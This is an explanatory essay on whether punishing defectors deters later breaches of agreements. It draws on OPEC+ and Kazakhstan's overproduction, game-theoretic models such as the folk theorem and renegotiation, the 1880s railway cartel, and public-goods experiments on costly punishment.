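# Does Enforcing an Agreement Against Defectors Deter Later Defection?

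## Defection, enforcement and deterrence defined

Defection is breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while the other parties keep it. Enforcement is a response to defection that takes away the defector's gain, adds a penalty, or both, at some loss to the enforcer. Agreements between governments, and many between companies, have no police force above the parties, so the response usually has to come from the other parties. Deterrence is preventing defection through the prospect of a response.

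A recent case comes from OPEC+, an alliance of oil-exporting countries led by Saudi Arabia and Russia, which sets production quotas for its members to support the oil price. Reuters' *OPEC+ issues new plan for oil cuts to compensate for overproduction* (2025) reports that Kazakhstan pumped 1.767 million barrels a day in February 2025 against a quota of 1.468 million. Kazakhstan's deputy energy minister acknowledged the breach in Argus Media's *Kazakhstan pushes Opec output above target*, saying "We fully understand we are overproducing." He explained that the foreign shareholders of the Tengiz oil field had started new production months before the government expected it.

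In March eight OPEC+ countries, including Kazakhstan, confirmed that they would start raising output. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by RTÉ, that anger at Kazakhstan was one of the deciding factors. In April the eight countries tripled the increase planned for May, according to Mint's *OPEC+ struggles to rein in Kazakhstan despite Saudi's ire* (2025). More oil lowers the price of every barrel Kazakhstan sells, and a source in Orda's *Kazakhstan Exceeds OPEC+ Quota Again* described the increases as perhaps partly a way to "punish violators with lower world prices". Punishment was at most part of the purpose, because the increases also suited Russia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Kazakh overproduction helped sway OPEC to approve output hike, sources say*.

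If this was enforcement, it had not brought its main target, Kazakhstan, into compliance by November. Kazakhstan was still producing 170,000 barrels a day above its production target and had yet to make the compensating cuts it had promised, according to Argus Media's *Opec boosts production in November*. Its output fell in December, but OilReview's *OPEC+ посилює компенсаційні скорочення* (2026) attributed the drop to a drone attack on an export terminal and bad weather in the Black Sea. The Astana Times' *UAE Exit Puts OPEC+ and Kazakhstan's Oil Strategy to Test* (2026) reported that the Emirates then left the alliance on 1 May 2026, during a war that had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Because of these events, later production figures reveal little about the 2025 response.

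### Why defection tempts parties that want the agreement

Kazakhstan said throughout that it remained committed to OPEC+, and it may well have meant it. A party can prefer the agreement to no agreement and still do better by breaking it. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested accomplices. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get lighter sentences if they both stay silent than if they both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) ranks the four possible payoffs from best to worst as defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone.

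The same structure arises with any number of parties. In an example with eight parties, each one that holds back loses 12 but produces a benefit of 2 for each of the eight, itself included. If all hold back, each receives 16, loses 12 and nets 4. If none does, each nets 0, so all eight prefer the agreement. But a party that defects alone still receives 2 from each of the seven others, loses nothing and nets 14, which is 10 more than if it had held back. It would gain the same 10 if some of the others had already defected, because its own restraint always takes 12 from it and returns only 2.

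Some agreements do not have this structure. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) gives the example of rules for handling emergencies at sea. Once everyone follows the same rules, nobody profits from departing from them, so enforcement is unnecessary. A school of international lawyers that Downs calls managerial holds that most treaty breaches come from vague wording or a lack of capacity, not from deliberate choice. Downs replies that governments can use vagueness and incapacity as excuses for deliberate breaches, and that they partly choose how much capacity to build. Kazakhstan fits either reading, because its government did not pick the start date at Tengiz but, according to Oil & Gas 360, does decide how much oil the country exports. The distinction matters because a threat can only influence conduct over which a party has some choice.

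### Deterring, compelling and setting an example

Deterrence means dissuading a party from something it has not yet done. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter on how states gain leverage from weapons they have not built, distinguishes this from compellence, the attempt to change the existing state of affairs. In an agreement, compellence means making a defector stop, or undo what it has done. The eight OPEC+ countries were trying to compel Kazakhstan when they met in April 2025 to discuss how to convince it to stop overproducing and to compensate, as reported in Arab News' *OPEC+ to meet over excess Kazakh oil output* (2025). If the prospect of a price fall had kept Kazakhstan within its quota in January, that would have been deterrence. A response can fail to compel and still deter, since other parties may be dissuaded by what happens to a defector that refuses to back down.

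Criminologists also distinguish two kinds of deterrence by whose conduct changes. Specific deterrence is the effect of enforcement on the later conduct of the party that suffered it. General deterrence is the effect of enforcement, or of readiness to enforce, on parties that have not defected. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, warns that the term "specific deterrence" can mislead, because being punished can also make people offend more.

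Kazakhstan's output through November 2025 is weak evidence against specific deterrence, because the motives behind the price fall were mixed. Iraq had also overproduced, but by November it was pumping 170,000 barrels a day below its target, so the two defectors behaved in opposite ways under the same market conditions. General deterrence is harder to observe because it consists of breaches that never happen. Downs points out that a record with few punishments could mean either that the threat works so well that nobody tests it or that the threat is irrelevant.

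A deterrent threat also includes a promise not to punish those who comply. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* uses the economist Thomas Schelling's example of "One more step and I shoot," which deters only if the other side believes that stopping will spare it. Lower oil prices are a poor deterrent by this standard because they hurt the members that kept to their quotas as well as those that did not.

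### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that defection brings a gain g, and that the other parties catch and answer it with probability p. Their answer takes the gain away and adds a penalty L. With probability 1 − p the defector keeps g, and with probability p it ends up with a loss of L, so its expected profit is (1 − p)g − pL. For a party that weighs expected gains against expected losses, the threat deters when this is zero or less, which is the same as

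p(L + g) ≥ g, or L ≥ g(1 − p)/p.

The table applies this to a gain of 10, the figure from the eight-party example.

| Chance of being caught and answered (p) | Penalty needed on top of losing the gain (L) | Expected profit if the response only takes back the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 9 |

The necessary penalty rises faster than the chance of a response falls. Reducing p fivefold, from 0.5 to 0.1, multiplies the necessary penalty by nine.

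Lawyers call a closely related rule the multiplier principle. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, traces it to Jeremy Bentham and, in modern economics, to Gary Becker. Under this principle, if a violation has a one-in-four chance of punishment, the penalty should be four times the harm. Courts multiply the harm to others because the aim is to make a company weigh that harm properly. Parties that want no defection at all have to base the penalty on the defector's gain, which can differ widely from the harm. In the eight-party example, a lone defector gains 10 and costs each of the others 2. If only one injured party recovers its loss, the defector still keeps 8.

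Craswell adds that deterrence depends on the probability of punishment that a would-be offender perceives, so even reliable monitoring does not deter people who don't know about it. He also shows that the full multiplier is often unnecessary, because the chance of punishment tends to rise with the seriousness of the offence. The same applies to agreements whose large breaches are easier to detect than small ones.

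For an agreement, the probability of a penalty, p, is the chance that the other parties detect a breach multiplied by the chance that they then agree it is a breach and act on it. If they detect a breach with probability 0.8 but act on only a quarter of those they detect, p is 0.2 and the penalty has to be 40. In the Kazakh case detection was virtually certain, so any shortfall in p came from how the others responded.

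False alarms make the condition harder to meet. Downs notes that when parties cannot observe each other well, some will retaliate against breaches that never took place. If a party that keeps the agreement still suffers the penalty L with probability q, its expected loss is qL, and the penalty must reach g(1 − p)/(p − q). With p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the required penalty rises from 10 to 12.5. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.05, it doubles from 90 to 180. Downs's remedy is to demand more evidence before responding, which lowers q but also lowers p, and to make the response heavier.

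### What it takes for aggression to go unrewarded

A common standard for enforcement is that aggression should go unrewarded, meaning that the aggressor must not keep what it took. The last column of the table shows the result of applying only this standard, by taking back the gain without adding a penalty. The defector still has an expected profit of (1 − p)g, because it keeps the gain if the others don't respond and breaks even if they do. With 10 to gain and even odds of a response, it can expect to come out 5 ahead.

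So taking back the gain deters on its own only if the response is certain, or if the attempt itself brings losses of at least (1 − p)g whether or not it succeeds. An army attacking fortifications suffers losses of this kind, but a country with a newly expanded oil field suffers hardly any. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) similarly conclude in *Punitive Damages* that American courts are ordinarily justified in awarding damages beyond compensation if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

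OPEC+'s compensation scheme does not meet even the standard of leaving defection unrewarded. OPEC+ asks overproducers to pump less later. If the later cuts equal the earlier excess and the price has not changed, an overproducer such as Kazakhstan gives back its gain, but it has had the use of the money in the meantime and pays no penalty. Most of Kazakhstan's cuts were due in 2026.

Downs says that political economists see no need to distinguish inflicting a cost from withdrawing a benefit, since both make defection less attractive. Equal amounts of either do deter equally. But recovering the gain from defection can take away at most g, while a penalty has no such limit, so when p is low most of the deterrent has to come from the penalty. Withdrawing some other benefit, such as a loan or a place in a later agreement, counts towards L.

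### Certainty and severity

Research on crime gives reason to doubt that a high L makes up for a low p as smoothly as the formula implies. Nagin concludes from his reviews that the certainty of apprehension deters far more reliably than the severity of punishment. In one of the studies he relies on, Lee and McCrary found no statistically significant drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when penalties jump. Helland and Tabarrok did find arrest rates about 20 percent lower among Californians whose next serious conviction would bring 25 years or more, but the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, when Sherman and Weisburd doubled police patrols at crime hot spots in a randomized experiment, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. The evidence on specific deterrence is discouraging, because prison leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly higher compared with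 milder sanctions.

Newer syntheses are more cautious about what is known. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) agrees that perceived certainty matters most but calls the effects generally weak, and cites a suggestion that a risk below roughly 30 percent has little or no influence on behaviour. If something similar held for agreements, the bottom row of the table would be wrong, and no penalty would make up for a one-in-ten chance of a response. Mears and Stafford's *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025) objects that most studies examine certainty, severity or speed alone, although every punishment combines all three. They consider it still unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters.

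These findings apply only partly to agreements. The weak results for severity come mostly from lengthening sentences that were already long, which Nagin interprets as diminishing returns. But he also finds that the threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. Penalties for breaking an agreement often start at zero, where an increase may have a large effect. Tyler reports that deterrence works for economically motivated crime but fails for acts in the heat of the moment, and a government or company deciding whether to exceed a quota is usually closer to the first kind. However, Nagin suspects that much of the deterrent effect of an arrest comes from family, friends and employers, and states have no obvious equivalent.

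The largest difference is that parties to an agreement have to punish defectors themselves. Nagin's evidence for certainty is almost entirely about the chance of being caught, where police and courts are already in place to deal with offenders. The condition therefore raises three questions about any real agreement. First, is the threat large enough relative to the gain, when much of L may consist of cooperation that the others withhold in later rounds? Second, will they carry out the threat once the defector has its gain and punishing it leaves them worse off? Third, if they do, will observers learn from it and expect a higher p when they are tempted to defect?

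## How the threat of retaliation can hold an agreement together

When an agreement runs over many rounds, a defector loses later benefits if the others stop cooperating, and that loss can outweigh the gain from defecting.

### An agreement among five parties

In each period, five parties decide separately whether to pay 1. Every payment gives 0.6 to all five, including the payer. If all pay, each receives 3 and nets 2. A party that pays nothing while the other four pay receives 2.4, so it gains 0.4 by defecting. If nobody pays, everyone gets 0. As in the eight-party example, no party has a reason to pay in a single round.

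Now let the rounds continue indefinitely. All five pay until someone defects, and after that nobody pays again. A defector gets 2.4 once and 0 from then on, while a party that complies gets 2 in every period. Comparing the two requires a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a party values the next period relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 is worth 1.8 today if it comes next period and 1.62 if it comes the period after, and the whole stream is worth 2/(1 − δ) = 20. Complying pays when

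2/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.4, which is the same as δ ≥ 1/6.

The threshold is low because the gain of 0.4 is small compared with the 2 per period that the defector gives up. At δ = 0.9 a defector loses future cooperation worth 18, so in theory the threat would deter even if the others retaliated against only one breach in 45. Tyler's doubts that small risks influence anyone apply here too.

The discount factor reflects both a party's patience and the chance that the agreement survives. If a party values the next period at 0.95 of the present one, but sees a one-in-five chance that the agreement will collapse before then for unrelated reasons, its effective discount factor is 0.76. A government that expects to lose office soon, or a company close to bankruptcy, may have a much lower discount factor.

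Deterring defection in this example also doesn't require ending cooperation permanently. With a one-period suspension, the defector loses 2δ, which exceeds the gain of 0.4 whenever δ is above 0.2. Short suspensions matter when parties can make mistakes, because a single misunderstanding would end the agreement if suspensions were permanent.

### What the folk theorem establishes

The general version of this result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) set out to strengthen a version about games that repeat without end in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. In that version, self-interested players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the five-party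 example, this lowest payoff is 0, because the worst the others can do to a party is to stop paying, and it can always stop paying too.

Friedman (1971) proved an early version of the theorem in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, using the permanent end of cooperation as the punishment. After any breach, all players go back to what they would do without an agreement. No player gains by departing from this punishment on its own, since a player that pays while the others don't loses 0.4. However, the threat can never make a defector worse off than it would have been without an agreement.

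Fudenberg and Maskin allow for harsher punishments. The other players hold the defector to the lowest payoff they can force on it, just long enough to wipe out its gain. Anyone who doesn't take part is punished next, and those who do take part receive slightly more afterwards as a reward. With three or more players, this works only if the players can reward one of them without rewarding everyone. The theorem fails in Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a three-player game where all players always receive the same payoff.

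The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it. Universal defection is also stable at every discount factor, because no party wants to pay if it expects the others not to. An unfair arrangement in which four parties pay and the fifth never does can be stable too. The fifth nets 2.4 and the others 1.4 each, and the four will keep paying at any δ above 2/9 if they expect everyone to stop as soon as one of them does. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) make the same point about price-fixing in *What Determines Cartel Success?* Cheating is tempting, but so are the profits from collusion, and theory alone cannot settle which will prevail. They conclude from a wide range of empirical studies that many cartels do survive.

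In theory, the threat of retaliation fails when an agreement has a known end date. In the last period there is no future cooperation to lose, so everyone defects. That makes the threat empty in the second-to-last period too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin note that experiments and anecdotes nonetheless point to cooperation in long games with a fixed end, and they show that a little uncertainty can explain it. If there is a small chance that the other parties are the kind that always cooperate until someone defects, even a purely self-interested party does better to cooperate until the end is near.

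### The effect of slow detection

So far the others have noticed a defection as soon as the period ended. If the detection lag is k periods, the defector collects 2.4 in each of them before cooperation stops. Complying then pays when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.4(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ^k ≥ 1/6, or δ ≥ (1/6)^(1/k).

| Periods before the others discover a defection (k) | Lowest discount factor at which complying pays |
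|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.86 |
| 52 | 0.97 |

The middle form of the condition, δ^k ≥ 1/6, is the easiest to interpret. A party complies if it values a payoff received when its defection would be discovered at least a sixth as much as the same payoff today. The agreement holds with a lag of up to 17 periods if δ = 0.9, but only up to 8 if δ = 0.8.

A heavier penalty can make up for a longer lag, but delay reduces its value just as it reduces the value of withheld cooperation. For a party with δ = 0.8 and a lag of 12 periods, defecting is worth about 11.2 and complying 10. The others therefore need a penalty worth 1.2 to that party today to offset the difference. Since the penalty arrives only after 12 periods, it has to be about 17, or more than eight periods' worth of cooperation, on top of ending the agreement.

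Detection at an unpredictable time deters defection better than detection after a fixed delay of the same average length. If the others have a one-in-ten chance of discovering a defection in each period, discovery takes ten periods on average, and complying is the better choice when δ is at least 0.67. If discovery always takes exactly ten periods, δ must be at least 0.84. Random checks deter more because a defector may lose everything in the first period, when the loss is discounted least. This favours inspections at random times over a fixed schedule, at least for parties that weigh risks as the model assumes.

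### A defection that wins outright

Retaliation works only if the defector still needs something from the others afterwards. A breakout is a defection meant to win a lasting advantage before the others can respond. In the limiting case, it succeeds completely and the winner collects 2.4 per period whatever the others do. Complying is then worth 2/(1 − δ) and defecting 2.4/(1 − δ), so defecting is better at every discount factor δ. With δ = 0.9, defecting yields 24 and complying yields 20. A harsher threat changes nothing, because by the time the others punish the winner, they can no longer affect its payoff. This case is equivalent to an infinite detection lag, for which the threshold discount factor rises to 1.

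Real attempts can fail, and those that do can still be punished. Suppose that winning would bring 10 per period, worth 100 at δ = 0.9, and that a failed attempt brings 2.4 once and ends cooperation. The attempt is worth more than the 20 from complying if its chance of success is above 18 percent. At a 50 percent chance, deterring it would take an extra penalty for failure of 62.4, more than three times the value of the whole agreement. As the chance of success approaches 100 percent, the necessary penalty grows without limit. The response window, the time in which the others can still undo the advantage, matters more than the penalty.

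### When bad luck looks like cheating

Often the parties can see that something has gone wrong but not whether anyone is to blame. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem for a cartel whose members see the market price but not how much the others sell. The price falls when a member secretly sells more than agreed, but also when customers buy less. In the model, members keep to the agreed output until the price drops below a trigger level. They then compete for a set number of periods as if there were no cartel, before returning to the agreement.

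In equilibrium no member of this cartel cheats. Price wars still break out, because demand sometimes drops on its own and lowers the price. The members may be quite sure that nobody cheated, but they have to go through with the price war. If they excused every low price as bad luck, cheating would carry no risk.

The five-party example can show how much this reduces the agreement's value. Suppose the parties see only whether each period's result was good or bad, and suspend all payments for a fixed number of periods after a bad one. Bad results happen even when everyone pays, but more often when one party does not. The table shows the shortest suspension that deters defection at δ = 0.9, and what the agreement is then worth to each party.

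| Chance of a bad result if all pay | Chance if one party defects | Shortest suspension that deters | Value of the agreement to each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 period | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 period | 18.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 5 periods | 11.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | None is long enough | 0 |

In the second row, five parties that never cheat spend one period in eleven punishing each other, even though the agreement is working as well as it can. An outsider who counted the suspensions would wrongly conclude that it kept breaking down. In the last row, results are such weak evidence of conduct that a party that complies is almost as likely to trigger a suspension as one that defects, so even a permanent suspension fails to deter defection.

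In an MIT lecture on cartels of this type, Ellison (2022) points out that the members do best by setting a price slightly below the one that would maximise their joint profit. Near the maximum, a small price cut barely reduces that profit, but it makes cheating less attractive.

Another remedy is better information about who is responsible. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove that the folk theorem still holds under imperfect monitoring if, roughly, a breach by one party leaves a different statistical pattern from a breach by any other. The parties can then penalise the likely culprit and transfer what it loses to the rest, instead of punishing everyone. The five parties cannot do this, because a missing payment looks the same whoever withheld it. Evidence of who broke an agreement can therefore be more useful for verification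 than further evidence that someone did.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

The best-known test of these ideas uses the Joint Executive Committee, a then-legal cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Ellison describes how its members, originally three railways, hired a consultant named Albert Fink, who announced the official rate each week and had workers count the loaded wagons leaving Chicago. The railways therefore knew how much each of them carried, but they could not see whether a competitor had secretly offered a customer a lower rate. A railway that lost traffic could not be certain whether a rival had undercut it or it had just had a bad week.

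Rates collapsed several times. The economist Robert Porter, in *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), proposed that these price wars were temporary punishments within a functioning cartel, whereas earlier writers had taken them as failed attempts to collude. Using weekly data from January 1880 to April 1886 (328 weeks), he tested whether changes in demand and cost could explain the price movements without any switching between cooperation and price war. He rejected that explanation based on the data.

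Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, compare ways of counting the weeks in which the cartel cooperated. Reports in the trade press give 203 of the 328 weeks, or 62 percent. Porter's estimate from prices and quantities gives 246, or 75 percent. An 1893 Senate report, which recorded when the cartel departed from the rate that all railways were supposed to charge, gives 251.

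| Year | Weeks in the data | Cooperative weeks, from press reports | Cooperative weeks, Porter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 (to April) | 16 | 7 | 16 |

The recovery in 1882 fits Porter's reading better than the older reading. After a year in which the press reported cooperation for only 15 weeks, the railways went back to the agreed rates and mostly kept to them for two years.

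Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested whether signs of cheating, such as one railway carrying an unusually large share of the grain, set off the price wars. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh's summary, he tried four such measures and found little evidence that any of them triggered a price war, but he found that unexpected changes in demand did. Mariuzzo and Walsh confirmed the effect of demand using grain prices, showing that price wars tended to follow when the New York grain price differed from what the futures market had predicted. Green and Porter's model produces this pattern, in which punishment follows bad luck without any sign that anyone cheated.

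Ellison claimed only "some support" for the model, and the cartel's troubles have other possible causes. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) points to the railways' heavy debts. In the terms of the five-party example, a firm that urgently needs cash has a low discount factor. The express companies of the period also ran a cartel, but they were all creditors, and their cartel had no breakdowns. Two cartels are too few to separate the effect of debt from that of other differences between the industries. Another railway also joined the trade in mid-1883, and the press reported cooperation in only 34 of the 104 weeks of 1884 and 1885. These records also can't show how much cheating the threat of a price war prevented, because the cartel never operated without that threat.

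### The cost to the parties that complied

Ending cooperation punishes the parties that complied as well as the one that defected. If one of the five parties defects and the other four keep paying, the defector nets 2.4 per period and the others 1.4 each. If the four stop paying, all get 0, so the four give up 5.6 in total to take 2.4 from the defector. With twenty parties and the same payoffs, nineteen compliers would give up 197.6 per period to take 11.4 from one defector. The larger the agreement, the less plausible it is that its members would end it over one breach, and a party tempted to defect can work this out too. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, show that in many games the prospect of renegotiating after a breach strictly limits how much cooperation the parties can sustain.

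Collective punishment is also fragile when some parties misbehave whatever the consequences. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) studies large populations whose members meet in pairs and rarely meet the same partner twice. Earlier theories relied on contagion, in which a party that suffers a defection defects against its next partner, and fear of the resulting collapse deters the first breach. Heller and Mohlin prove that this deterrent fails once even a small fraction of the population follows fixed habits.

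They find that cooperation can survive under a more tolerant rule. Parties cooperate with a partner who has no known defections, sometimes defect against one with a single known defection, and always defect against one with two or more. The rule works only where a party gains more by defecting against a partner who defects than against one who cooperates. This setting differs from an agreement whose members all watch each other, but the result is a reason to doubt that the harshest response to a first breach is always the safest.

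The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines how such a blunt threat works in environmental treaties. In its basic model, when a country leaves a treaty, the remaining members do whatever then serves them best as a group, rather than ending the treaty to punish the country that left.

Under this assumption, only two of the five parties stay in the agreement. If one party leaves, the remaining four still net 1.4 each by paying, so they continue, and the party that left gets 2.4 instead of 2. A second party can then raise its payoff from 1.4 to 1.8 by leaving, and a third from 0.8 to 1.2. The last two net 0.2 each, and neither leaves, because the other would then stop paying and both would get 0.

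The table repeats the calculation with smaller benefits from each payment.

| Benefit of each payment to every party | Net gain per party if all five pay | Parties that the agreement can hold | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.2 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 40% |

The agreement keeps all its members only when it achieves little. When each payment brings large benefits, a small group has reason to keep paying without the rest, so any one of the others can leave without ending the agreement. Barrett similarly found that a self-enforcing treaty can have many members when full cooperation gains little over countries acting separately, but only a few when the gains are large.

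Barrett's conclusions are more pessimistic than the folk theorem's because the two rest on different assumptions about what happens after a breach. With the payoffs of the original example, all five parties comply at any discount factor above 1/6 if they believe that one defection ends cooperation for good, but only two comply if they expect the others to keep cooperating without the defector.

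## Who punishes, and why they would bother afterwards

A threat is credible if the threatener would still want, or be bound, to carry it out after the defection. Many threats are not credible. Punishing a defector burdens the parties who do it and does not undo the breach, so they may prefer to do nothing. If several parties could punish the defector, each would prefer that another did it.

### After detection

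The American strategist Fred Iklé raised the first problem in January 1961, in a *Foreign Affairs* article called "After Detection—What?" Governments were discussing a nuclear test ban, and the debate was mostly about how to detect secret tests. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes Iklé's warning that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

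Iklé gave several reasons why the reaction might be weak. The injured country may not want to endanger its other plans over a breach that has already happened. World opinion has little effect, partly because "memory is so short". Economic and political sanctions are hard to keep up, and he expected them to impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones.

An earlier study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), separated military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. Restoring that situation only leaves aggression unrewarded, which Iklé described from the violator's point of view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Going further deters better, but it requires what he called a "double sacrifice". The injured countries have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, both of which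 arms control is meant to reduce.

Governments that want to avoid this sacrifice can dispute the evidence instead. Roberts describes how American allies came to doubt Washington's accusations after it failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join punitive measures. It is hard for outsiders to tell these governments from those that sincerely doubt the evidence.

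### Why the parties would rather forgive

The formal version of Iklé's problem is renegotiation. The folk theorem requires only that no player gains by backing out of a punishment on their own, so it allows punishments that all the players would gain by abandoning together.

Suppose one party in the five-party example defects despite the threat to end cooperation for good. Carrying out the threat leaves every party with 0, while resuming payments is worth 20 to each at δ = 0.9. The defector only has to propose resuming them. If the others would accept, the threat was never credible, and a party that foresees this can defect repeatedly.

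Farrell and Maskin consider it inconsistent to assume that players know cooperation is possible and yet give it up for good because one of them cheated once. According to a review of van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), in the usual proof of the folk theorem the punisher has a reason to punish only because the original defector would otherwise punish it for being lenient. This is odd because in practice the defector is the party least likely to insist on its own punishment.

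A threat survives renegotiation if carrying it out benefits the injured party. Farrell and Maskin use a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets −1. After a breach, the defector has to cooperate for one period while the injured player defects, and then both return to cooperation. The defector gains 1 from the breach and loses 3 in the following period. The injured player gets 3 during the punishment instead of the usual 2, so it has no reason to forgive early. The defector accepts the punishment because refusing would only postpone it. This scheme works at any discount factor of at least 1/3, which is also the minimum needed for the threat of permanently ending cooperation to deter a breach.

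The compensating cuts that OPEC+ demanded from Kazakhstan resemble this arrangement, since the other members gain when Kazakhstan pumps less. They also show its weak point, which is that the defector has to carry out its own punishment.

With five parties, it is harder to find a punishment that benefits those who impose it. If each party can pay only 1 or nothing, the four that complied can all net 2 only when everyone pays, so any punishment hurts them too. But suppose the defector can pay 2, and does so in the period after the breach, while three of the others pay 1 and the fourth pays nothing. Everyone receives 3, so the defector nets 1, the three that pay net 2 and the fourth nets 3. None of the four loses anything by punishing. If the defector refuses, it gets 1.8 but faces the same demand a period later, which leaves it worse off at δ = 0.9. Fines that go to the injured parties, or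 a transfer of quota from the defector to the others, are therefore more credible than suspending an agreement that benefits everyone.

Renegotiation also makes lopsided agreements harder to sustain. Farrell and Maskin calculate which splits of the largest possible joint profit two colluding firms could sustain. If the firms compete by choosing quantities, each must receive more than a ninth of the profit, and if they compete on price, almost a third. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any split that left both with something. The firm with the smaller share is harder to threaten, because the other firm has to push it below that share while still earning at least its own larger share.

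Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an incorrect step in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it under slightly more demanding conditions. More importantly, Farrell and Maskin doubted that their concepts were appropriate for more than two players, because some players could then make a separate deal among themselves.

### Leaving the cost to others

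Even when punishing a defector would benefit the other parties as a group, each of them may wait for another to do it. A party that keeps the agreement but leaves the burden of punishment to others is called a second-order free rider.

Suppose that one of the five parties has stopped paying while the other four continue, and that one costly act by any of the four would make it resume paying from the next period on. At δ = 0.9, the resumed payments are worth 5.4 to each of the four. If the act costs 2, a party that acts alone gains 3.4, but it would gain 5.4 if another party acted instead, so each has a reason to wait. If the act costs 6, no party will act alone, although the resumed payments are worth 21.6 to the four together.

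Parties also differ in how much a breach harms them. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, while East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq. In agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, it was always clear whom a breach injured, but a breach of a treaty with many members can seriously threaten only a few of them.

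The problem is more severe for some forms of punishment than for others. *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (Otto, 2026) compares three responses to a cheat: ending the relationship, warning others and taking revenge. Victims often benefit from ending the relationship. It is less clear why they would go to the trouble of warning others about someone they already know to be dishonest, or take revenge when they could walk away. A party may punish to build a reputation for doing so, but that benefit depends on who is watching.

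The Maghribi traders of the eleventh century shipped goods around the Mediterranean through distant agents and relied on warnings about those who cheated. *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement* (Hajikhameneh and Rubin, 2017) describes how a trader who felt cheated wrote long letters to the others. The letters were expensive to write and send, and he was unlikely to deal with the same agent again, so they did not serve his narrow financial interest. The system still worked for more than a century. Modern diamond dealers can report a cheat at little cost because their exchanges collect and share the information. Lowering the cost of punishment reduces the free-riding problem without requiring anyone to be public-spirited.

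### What people do in experiments

Many people in laboratory experiments punish defectors at their own expense. These experiments typically use a public-goods game, which has the same structure as the five-party example except that players choose how much to contribute.

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi ran an influential early version in Japan in 1986. Members of four-person groups could pay into a fund used to fine whoever had contributed least, and cooperation rose when the fines were heavy. He then repeated the experiment with 48 American groups and got the same main results. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more without a system of fines, but he did not find the difference he had predicted in how much the two nationalities would pay for such a system.

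In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran an experiment in which students could not benefit later from punishing. They put 240 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 units per round. Each unit a student contributed returned 0.4 to all four members, so it cost the student a net 0.6 and gave the other three 1.2 in total. Students then saw what the others in their group had contributed and could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another member. No two students were in the same group twice, so a punisher gained nothing if a defector later contributed more.

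Over six rounds, 84 percent of the students punished someone at least once. In about three-quarters of the punishments, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Contributions rose from round to round when students could punish and fell when they could not. In another experiment by the same economists, groups stayed together for ten rounds. In the last round, about four in five players contributed everything when punishment was allowed, while about half contributed nothing when it was not. Theory predicts that purely self-interested players would neither punish nor contribute in the last round.

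Punishment also destroys wealth. In the 2002 experiment, each unit spent on punishment cost the group 4 units in total, and in short games this can use up the gains from better cooperation. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, 2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Over 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned clearly more than groups that could not, because they rarely had to punish once cooperation was established. A deterrent should work this way, with high costs early and few later.

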